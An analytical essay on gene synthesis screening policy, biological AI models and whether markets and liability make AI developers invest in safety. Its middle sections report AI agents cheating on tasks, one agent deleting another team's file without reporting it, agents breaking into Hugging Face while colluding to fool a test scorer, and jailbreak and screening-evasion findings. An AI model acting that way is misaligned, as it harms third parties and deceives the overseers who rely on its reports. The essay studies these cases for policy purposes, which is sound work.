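Leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members agree to check both sequences and customers. Members include GenScript, Thermo Fisher, Twist Bioscience, IDT and Eurofins. RAND cites an estimate that these five companies together earn roughly 45 to 50 per cent of the world's gene synthesis revenue. The consortium has long claimed that its members account for about 80 per cent of the market, but that figure dates from 2009 and RAND notes that it remains unverified.

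Coverage looks much worse if we count companies. RAND cites a map of 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries. Of these suppliers, 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. Little is known about the other 915. Many of them probably make only short strands, since IFP counts just 200 or so suppliers of gene-length DNA. Some suppliers ask customers very little. IFP says it had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to a shared office with "zero questions".

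The pattern fits Shavell's argument that companies with more to lose take more care. A multinational would suffer badly if its DNA contributed to an epidemic, while a company with ten employees could lose only its few assets. But large suppliers can also spread the cost of software and specialist staff over more orders, so their greater care does not prove that fear of damages motivates them.

A small DNA supplier probably has little financial reason to screen. The British think tank estimated that every £1 spent on mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 of benefits by helping to prevent pandemics. On that estimate, a supplier that considered only its own losses would need to bear at least 29 per cent of the harm that screening would prevent (£1 out of £3.50) for screening to pay for itself. It would probably bear almost none, because without good records investigators would struggle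 to trace misused DNA to the company that made it.

Suppliers also tend to think the danger is small. There is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon with synthetic DNA, and most people who ordered it to do harm would fail for lack of skill, though AI may be making skill less of a barrier. IFP's authors helped fund an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some of them with help from AI. The models of mid-2025 didn't substantially improve performance on the full set of tasks, but the groups with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Today's models are far more capable, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI could help a novice now.

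#### Why partial coverage does so little

One supplier's decision to screen does little good when few others do. Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled a malicious buyer who can try again after a refusal. In their model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent hardly reduced the danger, but above 50 or 60 per cent, further increases reduced it a great deal.

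A simpler calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose a dangerous buyer tries three suppliers at random, and every supplier that screens would refuse the order. If a share c of suppliers screen, the chance that all three refuse is c³. Raising c from 10 to 20 per cent increases that chance from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent, while raising c from 70 to 80 per cent increases it from 34 to 51 per cent. The first companies to screen therefore pay the full cost but achieve very little unless most of their competitors follow.

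Sentinel Bio aims for 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030. It doesn't insist on 100 per cent, because a dangerous buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen risks a police investigation with every order. Publishing a list of the suppliers that screen would help them win customers, but it would also show dangerous buyers which companies to avoid.

### From voluntary guidance to NSTM-6

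For most of the history of nucleic acid screening, the US government asked suppliers to screen but did not require it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort back to 2002, when scientists first built a poliovirus from synthetic material. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2023 revision also covers benchtop synthesisers.

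Under its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, the White House tried in April 2024 to require anyone who received federal money for life-science research to buy DNA from suppliers that screened. This could reach a large share of the market, because the government funds about 75 per cent of US life-science research, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), though its share of DNA orders could be quite different.

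The framework changed some suppliers' behaviour. Nineteen organisations publicly declared that they complied, and IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Customers gain almost nothing from checks on other people's orders, but the framework gave them a financial reason to demand those checks. However, suppliers only had to declare that they screened, and later tests showed that some that claimed to screen did it badly.

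President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework in May 2025. The replacement, NSTM-6, arrived on 5 November 2026, which was 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its main requirements:

- **Buyers.** Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
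- **Suppliers.** To earn a certificate, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, has verified. It also has to check who its customers are, report any order that the software flags, and store its records for eight years or more.
- **Machines.** A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for machines working offline.
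- **Penalties.** A violation can cost a grantee its funding immediately and bar it from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The last penalty may matter most in practice. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars in grants has a very strong reason to stop its staff from using an uncertified supplier, even if a scientist who wants a cheap strand quickly has little reason to think about epidemics. NIST will also test suppliers and their software, so companies can no longer qualify just by declaring that they screen. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

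#### What the policy leaves out

NSTM-6 doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may screen everybody because running two systems is a nuisance. A supplier with only private customers can still skip screening and keep its cost advantage over those that screen. Somebody planning to misuse DNA is also unlikely to have federal funding, so NSTM-6 probably wouldn't cover their order.

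Optional certification has another drawback. Grantees have to know which suppliers are certified, and a dangerous buyer could use the same information to find suppliers that are not. If every supplier had to screen, a list of certified suppliers would not help such a buyer avoid screening.

Several scientists welcomed the policy but found other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but objects that it leaves shorter pieces of DNA unchecked. He also expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, because the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace old machines. She adds that there are other ways to alter an organism, and wants more spending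 on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly.

A future president could also weaken or cancel the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that such reversals could discourage companies from investing in screening. A supplier will be slow to buy software and hire staff to comply with a rule that may be dropped after the next election.

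### Bills that would cover every buyer

In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, wherever the company is based. Auditors would test suppliers by placing fake dangerous orders at random times. The bill would also set up a confidential way to detect suspicious patterns across suppliers that no single supplier could see. To limit the burden, Commerce could exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let suppliers offer universities with good records a faster review.

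A court could order a company that broke the rules to stop, and award damages of up to $750,000. How well the damages would deter a company depends on its size. If screening costs $1.40 an order, a supplier with 100,000 orders a year would save $140,000 by not screening, so the maximum damages would deter it if the yearly chance of paying them were above about one in five. A supplier with a million orders a year would save $1.4 million, more than the maximum for a single award. For large suppliers, the court order and the loss of federally funded customers would probably matter more.

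Unlike under ordinary liability, a supplier would owe these damages for failing to screen even if nobody came to harm, so the government wouldn't need to wait for an epidemic and then work out whose DNA had caused it.

The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills into one law that covers all suppliers, with Commerce writing the rules and NIST testing the software. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

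The table shows how the American approach has changed.

| Measure | Who has to comply | How the government checks |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | It doesn't |
| Framework of 2024 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Suppliers declare that they screen |
| NSTM-6 (2026) | Buyers with federal life-science funding | NIST tests suppliers and software |
| S. 3741 (proposed) | Every supplier to US customers | Audits and surprise tests |

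### Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which would also require suppliers to check that customers have a legitimate need for risky products. The Act was still a draft in July 2026, when Acelas and colleagues wrote that the requirements might arrive late that year.

RAND estimated that a law covering everyone would bring average net benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €1.1 billion from a condition on EU research grants and €193 million from voluntary guidance. On these figures, a grant condition would achieve only about a quarter of the net benefit of a full mandate. NSTM-6 may achieve a larger share because the federal government funds so much American research.

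The exact sums are unreliable because they depend on the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The ranking is more convincing because it depends on how many suppliers each measure covers. If a measure persuades only some suppliers, a dangerous buyer can still try many others.

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 and has since shown some interest in the think tank's estimate that a mandate would be worth £150 million a year after costs. In February 2026, the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the think tank had been invited to present its findings to the science department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). New Zealand has proposed mandatory screening in a bill on gene technology.

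*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that if one country requires screening on its own, laboratories could turn to cheaper foreign suppliers with no duty to screen. The Senate bill deals with this by covering foreign companies that sell to Americans. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. This should work well for suppliers with many American customers, but it gives little incentive to companies that sell only in their own countries, and about a third of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in China.

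### Why do suppliers and AI executives want a law?

Twist Bioscience, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the Senate bill, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office. Beal and Alexanian explain that a mandate would add little to the costs of a supplier that already screens, while its careless rivals would lose their price advantage. The suppliers may therefore support the bill out of self-interest, a sincere wish for safety, or both.

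The details need careful scrutiny, because large companies could ask for standards that small competitors can't afford. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, that uniform rules would make this less likely, and point out that small suppliers can use free screening software. That is a good answer for sequence checks, but customer checks need staff, so the worry is more reasonable there, at least until AI tools make those checks cheap.

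In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories argue that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone could trace it, and ask for one national standard instead of conflicting laws.

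The DNA suppliers are asking for regulation of their own industry, while the AI executives are asking mainly for regulation of someone else's. Screening would make it less likely that somebody could turn advice from a chatbot into a pathogen, and AI companies would pay almost nothing for it. The request can still be reasonable, since society should want DNA suppliers to do the screening if it prevents more harm per dollar than another filter on a chatbot. But signing the letter is weak evidence of how much AI companies would spend on safety themselves.

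### AI models for biology

Specialised models trained on DNA and protein data are a concern alongside general chatbots. Universities and non-profit institutes build many of them. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, for example, develops tools that design new proteins, and the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners built Evo 2, which was trained on the genomes of a huge range of organisms. Google DeepMind and several start-ups also build such models.

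These tools have great medical value, and some can already design working biological systems. IFP reports that scientists used Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria, some different enough from anything in nature to count as new species. The same capabilities could help people who want to cause harm. A study in *Science* found that protein-design tools from around 2023 could rewrite dangerous sequences so that screening software missed them. Developers have since updated the software. When researchers tested a few harmless proteins rewritten in a similar way, the proteins didn't reliably work.

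Only 3 per cent of biological design tools had any safeguards in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Some tools may not need them, such as a model that predicts how stable an enzyme is, so the share of the riskiest tools that have safeguards would be a more useful number.

Academic developers don't face the same commercial pressures as OpenAI or Anthropic, but they have other reasons to neglect safeguards. They gain reputation and future grants when other scientists use and cite their work, and they can also be racing to publish first. Restricting access to a model or removing useful data from it makes it less popular, while the benefit goes to strangers. A research group also has few assets for a court to take and rarely employs anyone to watch for misuse.

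Open release makes the problem harder to correct later. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can monitor requests, block a suspicious user or fix a fault. Once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and change it. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, but someone with the weights, the missing data and enough skill could train it on those viruses. The developer therefore has to pay for safeguards before release, without subscription income to cover the cost, and can't be sure the safeguards will last.

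Open release also has large benefits, because scientists everywhere can check a model, improve it and use it to find treatments. A sensible policy would restrict only the few models whose dangers outweigh these benefits. Funders are well placed to apply such restrictions, since they could make safeguards a condition of a grant, much as NSTM-6 does for DNA purchases.

Some developers are working on safeguards that would help suppliers. Google DeepMind has built a trial version of SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A supplier could use the mark to learn where a design came from. The benefit depends on how many developers adopt it and how many suppliers look for it, so developers and suppliers each have little reason to go first.

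### How biotechnology differs from AI

Safeguards are much cheaper for DNA suppliers than for frontier AI developers. Screening adds at most about 2 per cent to the price of a typical order, while OpenAI's internal monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is wide. DNA suppliers also know roughly what to look for, whereas AI developers are still learning which safeguards work, so a law requiring them to install effective ones would be much harder to write or enforce.

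DNA is also easier than AI to control at a single point, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and a supplier can inspect an order before shipping it. This is true even though far more companies can make a gene than can train a frontier AI model. An AI developer can inspect requests too, but an innocent question and a dangerous one may look identical. Some AI accidents don't involve a customer at all, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

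DNA suppliers also gain less from speed than AI developers do. A supplier that delivers two days early may win an order, but its rivals can compete for the next one on equal terms. An AI developer that gets ahead may use its best model to build a better one, and investors may value it as a future monopoly. A DNA supplier can therefore obey a common rule without fearing that it will lose the whole market over a few months' delay, which helps explain why leading suppliers support such a rule.

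Suppliers have left large gaps in screening for almost two decades, even though screening costs about a dollar an order. This is good evidence that companies can underinvest in safety without a race for a huge prize. Ordinary price competition is enough when most of the harm would fall on strangers. If the same is true of AI, slowing the race would remove only part of the problem.

DNA suppliers may become a less convenient place to put safeguards. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote for Sentinel Bio, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, that advances in AI and DNA assembly had made many existing screening methods inadequate on their own. Benchtop synthesisers move production into the customer's laboratory, where the manufacturer has less control, much as developers have less control over open AI models. Manufacturers could still build strong protections into new machines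 far more cheaply than they could add them to thousands of old ones. As far as Sentinel Bio can tell, nobody works on this full-time.

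## When does the market reward safety?

Large DNA suppliers have screened orders since 2009 without being legally required to, so companies do sometimes pay for safety voluntarily. The best argument for relying on the market is that several groups can hurt a careless company. Buyers can go elsewhere, business customers can demand proof of safety before they sign, and skilled employees can leave. Rivals can also put pressure on the company, because its accident might frighten their customers too. How well this works depends on who sees a failure and who is harmed by it.

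### Why buyers dislike agents that cheat

Many businesses that buy AI worry about its reliability and security. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a 2026 survey of 820 decision-makers in which 55 per cent named reliability and made-up answers as a top challenge, and 53 per cent named privacy and security. Developers have good reason to address these concerns because business customers can provide much of their revenue. Business products bring in around 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

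These buyers should care about cheating by AI agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives agents ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat, and it recorded the rates of 0.8 to 62.8 per cent mentioned earlier. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

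| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a reason for other testers to repeat the public tests.

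Suppose a business gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a month, and each instance of cheating costs $20 to fix. An agent that cheats on 10 per cent of tasks would cost the business $20,000 a month in repairs, and one that cheats on 1 per cent would cost $2,000. The business should therefore be willing to pay up to $18,000 a month more for the more honest agent.

The market will reward safety only if buyers notice when AI agents cheat, which even specialists find difficult. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and still treats its counts of cheating as a lower bound.

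#### Do honest models sell better?

Nobody has shown that buyers reward developers whose models cheat less. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least on Gray Swan's tracker, and both sell a lot to businesses. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead mainly to its early focus on business customers. That focus could have led Anthropic to make its agents more honest, or it could have produced the sales by itself. Buyers have also had little time to react to the tracker, which Gray Swan launched only on 1 December.

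A good test would compare sales of each model before and after the results came out, adjusting for price and ability. A cheap, fast model may keep selling well even if it cheats often, because some buyers use it for tasks where cheating is easy to spot.

Buyers who insist on honest agents may also protect other people. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If that holds generally, paying for honest agents also lowers the risk of an AI escaping control. It is unclear by how much, because a developer could train a model not to cheat on office work without making it safe in situations that customers never see.

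### Why the same buyers won't pay to prevent a pandemic

Now suppose a safeguard against biological misuse costs a developer $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in a million. The safeguard prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, five times its cost. The developer has 100,000 business customers with 1,000 employees each, and passes on the cost by charging every customer $20 more a year.

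If the harm would fall evenly on the world's eight billion people, the safeguard is worth $1.25 to each customer and its staff combined, so customers would rather keep the $20. Even if all the customers negotiated together, they would offer only $125,000, because they and their staff make up one-eightieth of the people the safeguard protects.

A customer deciding alone has little reason to pay more for a safer product. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who generally favours free markets, compares the problem to buying bread in a town with noisy bakeries. Everyone might prefer that all the bakeries were quiet, but one person's choice of bread barely changes the noise, so people buy the cheaper loaf from a noisy bakery. Similarly, a business that switches to a safer AI model pays the whole price difference but hardly changes what the developer does.

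Safeguards can also make a product worse for honest customers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts written by experts, some hazardous and some harmless. One Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts in October 2026, but about 57 per cent in early November. A biologist would notice that improvement immediately, but very few customers would have found out if the model had also begun to answer more of the hazardous prompts.

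Yet developers do spend money on safeguards against biological misuse. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the British institute needed about five hours to get past a model's protections against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. If developers invested in safeguards only because customers demanded them, you would expect the biological protections to be among the weakest.

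A case from November 2026 is similar. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. In one version, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that block dangerous biology, to show how the model behaved without them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), this version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so OpenAI's fix addressed a fault that ordinary customers would probably never have noticed.

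Companies may do safety work because they fear a disaster, expect regulation or have staff who care about it. But their leaders can later decide that these reasons matter less, and cut the work without losing many customers.

### What does an accident cost?

Accidents can be very expensive for a company when they kill its customers. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. When Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, the company lost about a quarter of its market value in a day.

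In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of them lived near the plant but were not its customers, so they could not press for safety by taking their business elsewhere. Union Carbide, whose subsidiary ran the plant, settled the claims for $470 million.

Three cases can't establish how much companies usually lose, and they differ in other ways, including which country's courts dealt with the harm. Regulators and courts also imposed much of the cost, so customers alone would have punished these companies less. The prospect of losing billions also didn't stop Boeing from selling a faulty plane. Still, nobody can hide a plane crash, and the passengers, the airline and the manufacturer all suffer from it. The danger of Vioxx took a controlled trial to reveal, because people who don't take the drug have heart attacks too.

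OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was more like Bhopal in that the victim was an outsider. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its part in it. The break-in didn't spoil what OpenAI's own customers had paid for, so they had little direct reason to leave.

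The main setback OpenAI has described is a delay to its research, much of it self-imposed. There is no good public estimate of any sales it lost. By November, its newest models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, so the episode may have improved them even without a large loss of customers.

#### When one accident hurts every company

An accident can also harm a company's rivals. OpenAI pointed out in 2019 that airlines as a group gain from strict safety rules, because people who trust flying buy more tickets. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up and paid for a private inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares what it learns with the rest of the industry.

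This gives companies a reason to watch one another. But each company still ignores the losses its own accident would cause its rivals, as in the race models. A shared inspector can reduce that problem. The nuclear companies also had a government regulator that could shut down their plants, and AI companies have no equivalent.

### Employees and investors

Employees can see failures that customers can't, because they read the test results and know which warnings managers ignored. They also have skills that rivals want. According to *The State of AI*, an employee named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He later resigned and told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead.

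A reputation for safety helps a company hire, but it may not make the industry much safer. If the most cautious researchers all gather at one developer, careless developers have fewer employees who might object. Resignations embarrass a company, but they have the same drawback because they remove the person most likely to insist on another test.

Reputation can also bring in customers. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Those people were responding to a publicized dispute about surveillance and weapons, and could hardly have been comparing how well each company protects its models from theft.

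A reputation for caution can also hurt a company. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In the same filing, Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus is meant to cover the risks to investors, since the law requires companies to warn people who might lose money on the shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic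 Files Its S-1*, thinks the company also plays down how much it would pay for safety, to look like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't expect most investors to reward expensive caution.

### Can a careful leader pull its rivals up?

Anthropic has long argued that it can make the whole industry safer by competing at the frontier. Its main tool for this was its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules about which dangerous abilities to test for and what safeguards to apply when a model has them. As the 2023 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* explains, a company with such a policy has to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fall behind, so it must solve the safety problems to keep growing. If every leading developer adopted one, the company that solved those problems first would pull ahead, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

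Anthropic's safety policy partly succeeded in influencing others. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, that some companies added filters against bioweapons similar to Anthropic's, and that California and New York later required developers to publish such policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz strongly criticizes Anthropic's later changes but agrees that it got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to act.

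Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, is less sure, because regulators could have pushed all three companies the same way. The timing makes that plausible, since the British government was asking leading developers to publish their safety policies in the autumn of 2023, before its international AI summit. Anthropic's example probably still helped, because copying a policy is easier than writing the first one, but nobody can say how much.

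The market's pull toward safety seems to be strongest when safeguards are cheap. Anthropic says it could add its filters against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost, but that the protections it once planned for much stronger models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Rivals don't always copy proven methods, either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold across four models, although every weakness the testers found had a known defence.

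A leading company can show its rivals which safety measures are possible, but it can't make them pay for those measures. By 2026, Anthropic itself was arguing that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

### Does safety pay for itself?

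Some safety work makes a product better, though race models usually assume that safety slows a company down. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots both better behaved and much more useful. Suppose, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that safety still slows a team down, but the AI works better as a result, which makes up a share k of the lost speed. When nobody knows how capable any team is, the level of safety that teams choose rises from μ/(en) to μ/(en(1−k)), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, μ at 2 and e at 1, safety work that makes up half the lost speed lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

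That is a large improvement, but it assumes that all safety work is equally useful to customers. Suppose instead that half the work pays for itself and the other half earns nothing. Companies would willingly do the first half, but competition would still push them to skimp on the second. Work on making agents honest falls mostly in the first half, while protection against biological misuse falls mostly in the second, especially when it leads a model to refuse harmless questions.

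Models also don't automatically become more resistant to misuse as they get smarter. Davies found that scores on ability tests explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attempts to get past their safeguards. He credits the gains in resistance to engineering work, which costs money.

### Are AI's external harms unusual?

Rich countries live comfortably with the dangers that cars, factories and power stations pose to strangers, and people may well learn to manage biased decisions, fraud and many other AI harms too. But customer demand alone didn't make drivers and factory owners careful. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* credits governments with cleaning up the air in wealthy cities, helped by instruments that could measure the pollution. Managing these AI harms will probably take regulation too.

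The essay also explains why the worst AI risks are harder to manage than a city's smoke. They cross borders, they may cause harm long after developers have profited, and experts disagree about whether they exist. Climate change shares the first two features, and governments have struggled with it for decades even though they can measure the warming.

### A rule for telling which risks the market handles

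The market works best when the buyer notices a failure, knows which product caused it and bears most of the loss.

| Failure | Who is likely to notice | Who pays | How well the market deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent cheats on a customer's task | The customer, sometimes late | Mostly the customer | Well, once cheating is visible |
| An agent leaks a customer's files | The customer | The customer and the people named in the files | Partly |
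| An agent breaks into another company during testing | The other company | Mostly the other company | Poorly |
| A model helps someone to make a pathogen | Perhaps nobody until people fall ill | Everyone | Hardly at all |

Suppose buyers would have borne a share b of the harm a precaution prevents, and they notice and will pay for a share q of their own benefit. Leaving aside the company's own losses, the precaution earns back its cost only if it prevents at least 1/(qb) dollars of harm for each dollar spent. If buyers bear 90 per cent of the harm from cheating and will pay for half of their benefit, the threshold is about $2.20. In the pandemic example, where b is one eightieth, the threshold is $80 even if buyers understand the danger perfectly and bargain as a group.

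Independent tests such as Gray Swan's can raise q, so publishing the results should make agents more honest. The tests don't change b, because even a customer who knows exactly how well a model resists misuse would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a pandemic.

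## Can liability and insurance make companies pay for catastrophes?

When customers won't pay for safety, courts can give a company a reason to invest in it by ordering the company to compensate the people it harms.

How much liability encourages companies to invest in safety depends on what victims have to prove. Negligence, the usual rule for accidents in the US, requires proof of carelessness, while strict liability requires only proof that the company caused the harm.

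### What negligence misses

Suppose a developer expects to earn $40 million from a new model before paying for safety or damages. The model has an 8 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and a $10 million safeguard would lower the chance to 5 per cent. The table shows the developer's expected profit if courts work perfectly.

| Rule | With the safeguard | Without it | What the developer does |
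|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $30 million | $40 million | Launches without the safeguard |
| Negligence | $30 million | −$40 million | Launches with the safeguard |
| Strict liability | −$20 million | −$40 million | Doesn't launch |

Both negligence and strict liability make the safeguard worth buying. Even with the safeguard, the model would cause $50 million in expected harm, more than the developer would earn. A careful developer has to pay for that harm only under strict liability, which therefore reduces risky activity as well as carelessness.

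But strict liability can also deter a launch that would do more good than harm. This would happen if customers gained $35 million from the model beyond what they paid for it, because the developer can't collect that $35 million.

In practice, compensation also depends on what victims can prove in court. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright, an English site with animal-disease laboratories. According to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), nobody could recover damages because negligence couldn't be proved against a specific party. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food.

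Proving carelessness could be harder still for AI. Victims have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and for some dangers nobody knows of one that works. Negligence law also gives developers more reason to adopt known safeguards than to look for new ones, since a court is unlikely to blame a company for failing to invent a safeguard.

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks for other people even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives blasting with dynamite as an example and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. Developing frontier AI can count as uncommon even though AI use is widespread, because few companies train frontier models. Similarly, few firms blast rock, even though nearly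 everyone uses the roads they clear.

### Weil's proposal: make small accidents expensive

Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a company still can't pay more than it has. After the worst disasters, there might be no courts left to make it pay. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes like these. He would make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller accidents. Courts normally reserve these damages, which are awarded on top of compensation, for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would allow them without either.

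Weil described a suitable case in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. An AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining, and some of them fall ill. The developer never wanted this, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done far more damage. If the developer only had to compensate the volunteers, it would not pay for the larger risk it took.

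Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault in a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, after which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $1 billion. The same fault has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $20 million accident. If the developer only has to compensate the victims of the smaller accident, it expects to pay $0.4 million. A $300 million fix that halved both risks would prevent about $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $0.2 million, so it wouldn't buy the fix.

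Weil's punitive damages would add the missing $1 billion to the developer's expected costs. Since the smaller accident has only a 1 in 50 chance, the award would have to be $50 billion. The fix would then save the developer about $500 million in expected costs, so it would be willing to pay $300 million for the fix.

#### Would courts award so much?

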